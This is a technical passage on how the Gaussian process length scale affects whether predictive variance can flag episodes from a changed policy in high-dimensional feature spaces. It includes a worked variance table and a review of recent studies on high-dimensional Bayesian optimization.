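With 100 independent standardized features, the distance between two unrelated episodes averages about 14, with a standard deviation of only 1. No unscored episode is close to a scored one, even if the same policy produced both. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that different points in high-dimensional spaces have very similar estimated uncertainties, which makes those uncertainties less useful for choosing the next experiment.

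The table shows how much the length scale matters. The calculation is original and assumes 200 scored episodes, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. All familiar episodes are at a squared distance of 200 from one another, and an episode from a changed policy is at a squared distance of 400 from all of them.

| Length scale | Variance, familiar unscored episode | Variance, changed policy |
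|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A fixed threshold of half the signal variance would flag the whole pool at a length scale of 10 and miss the changed policy at 30. The leave-one-out threshold would separate familiar episodes from those of the changed policy at 10, 30 and 100, because it moves with the variance of familiar episodes. At a length scale of 3, nothing separates them. Real features are usually correlated, which makes distances vary more than in this example and makes the episodes easier to separate.

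Hvarfner and colleagues found the same loss of information at a fixed length scale. With inputs between 0 and 1 and a length scale of 0.5, the kernel matrix of 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions was indistinguishable from that of unrelated points. Since typical distances grow with $\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, they centered the prior for the length scale on values that grow at that rate. With this change and the fixed signal variance, a plain Gaussian process matched or beat specialized methods on most of their real-world tasks, the largest with 6,392 features.

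Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, traced many earlier failures to the near-zero gradients caused by a short starting length scale. With a starting length scale of 0.5, training failed at $d = 200$ inputs with the squared exponential kernel and at 400 with a Matérn kernel. Making the starting length scale proportional to $\sqrt d$ largely solved the problem.

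In a more recent comparison, Doumont and colleagues ran seven methods, including random search, on six problems with 60 to 6,392 input dimensions. They found no compelling evidence that more complex models beat a well-implemented Gaussian process, so high dimension alone is not a reason to reject Gaussian processes.

However, these studies measure how good a solution the search finds, not whether the variance is high far from the data. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attribute good results at around 1,000 dimensions to searching near the best known point rather than to a model that fits well everywhere. Doumont and colleagues dispute part of this explanation because removing the deliberate local sampling from Hvarfner's method made no difference on their problems. But they did not measure the variance far from the data either.

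Linear models also suggest that a model can guide a search well without being able to flag unfamiliar behavior through high uncertainty. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes a modified linear kernel for high-dimensional search, and Doumont and colleagues count the method among the six strongest. But the kernel has at most about as many independent directions as there are input dimensions, so enough labels can determine the whole function, as with random features.

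Hvarfner and colleagues' prior also does little to prevent long length scales. Its most likely value is about $0.2\sqrt d$, but half of its probability lies above $4.1\sqrt d$. At that length scale, even opposite corners of the input space have a correlation of 0.97, so a single score would nearly determine the reward everywhere. For standardized features, the most likely value corresponds to about $0.7\sqrt d$, or 7 for 100 features. At 7, the familiar and changed episodes in the table would have variances of 0.87 and 1.00. The most likely value is a good starting point for a scorer, but a user who relies on the variance should add a narrower prior or a firm upper limit.
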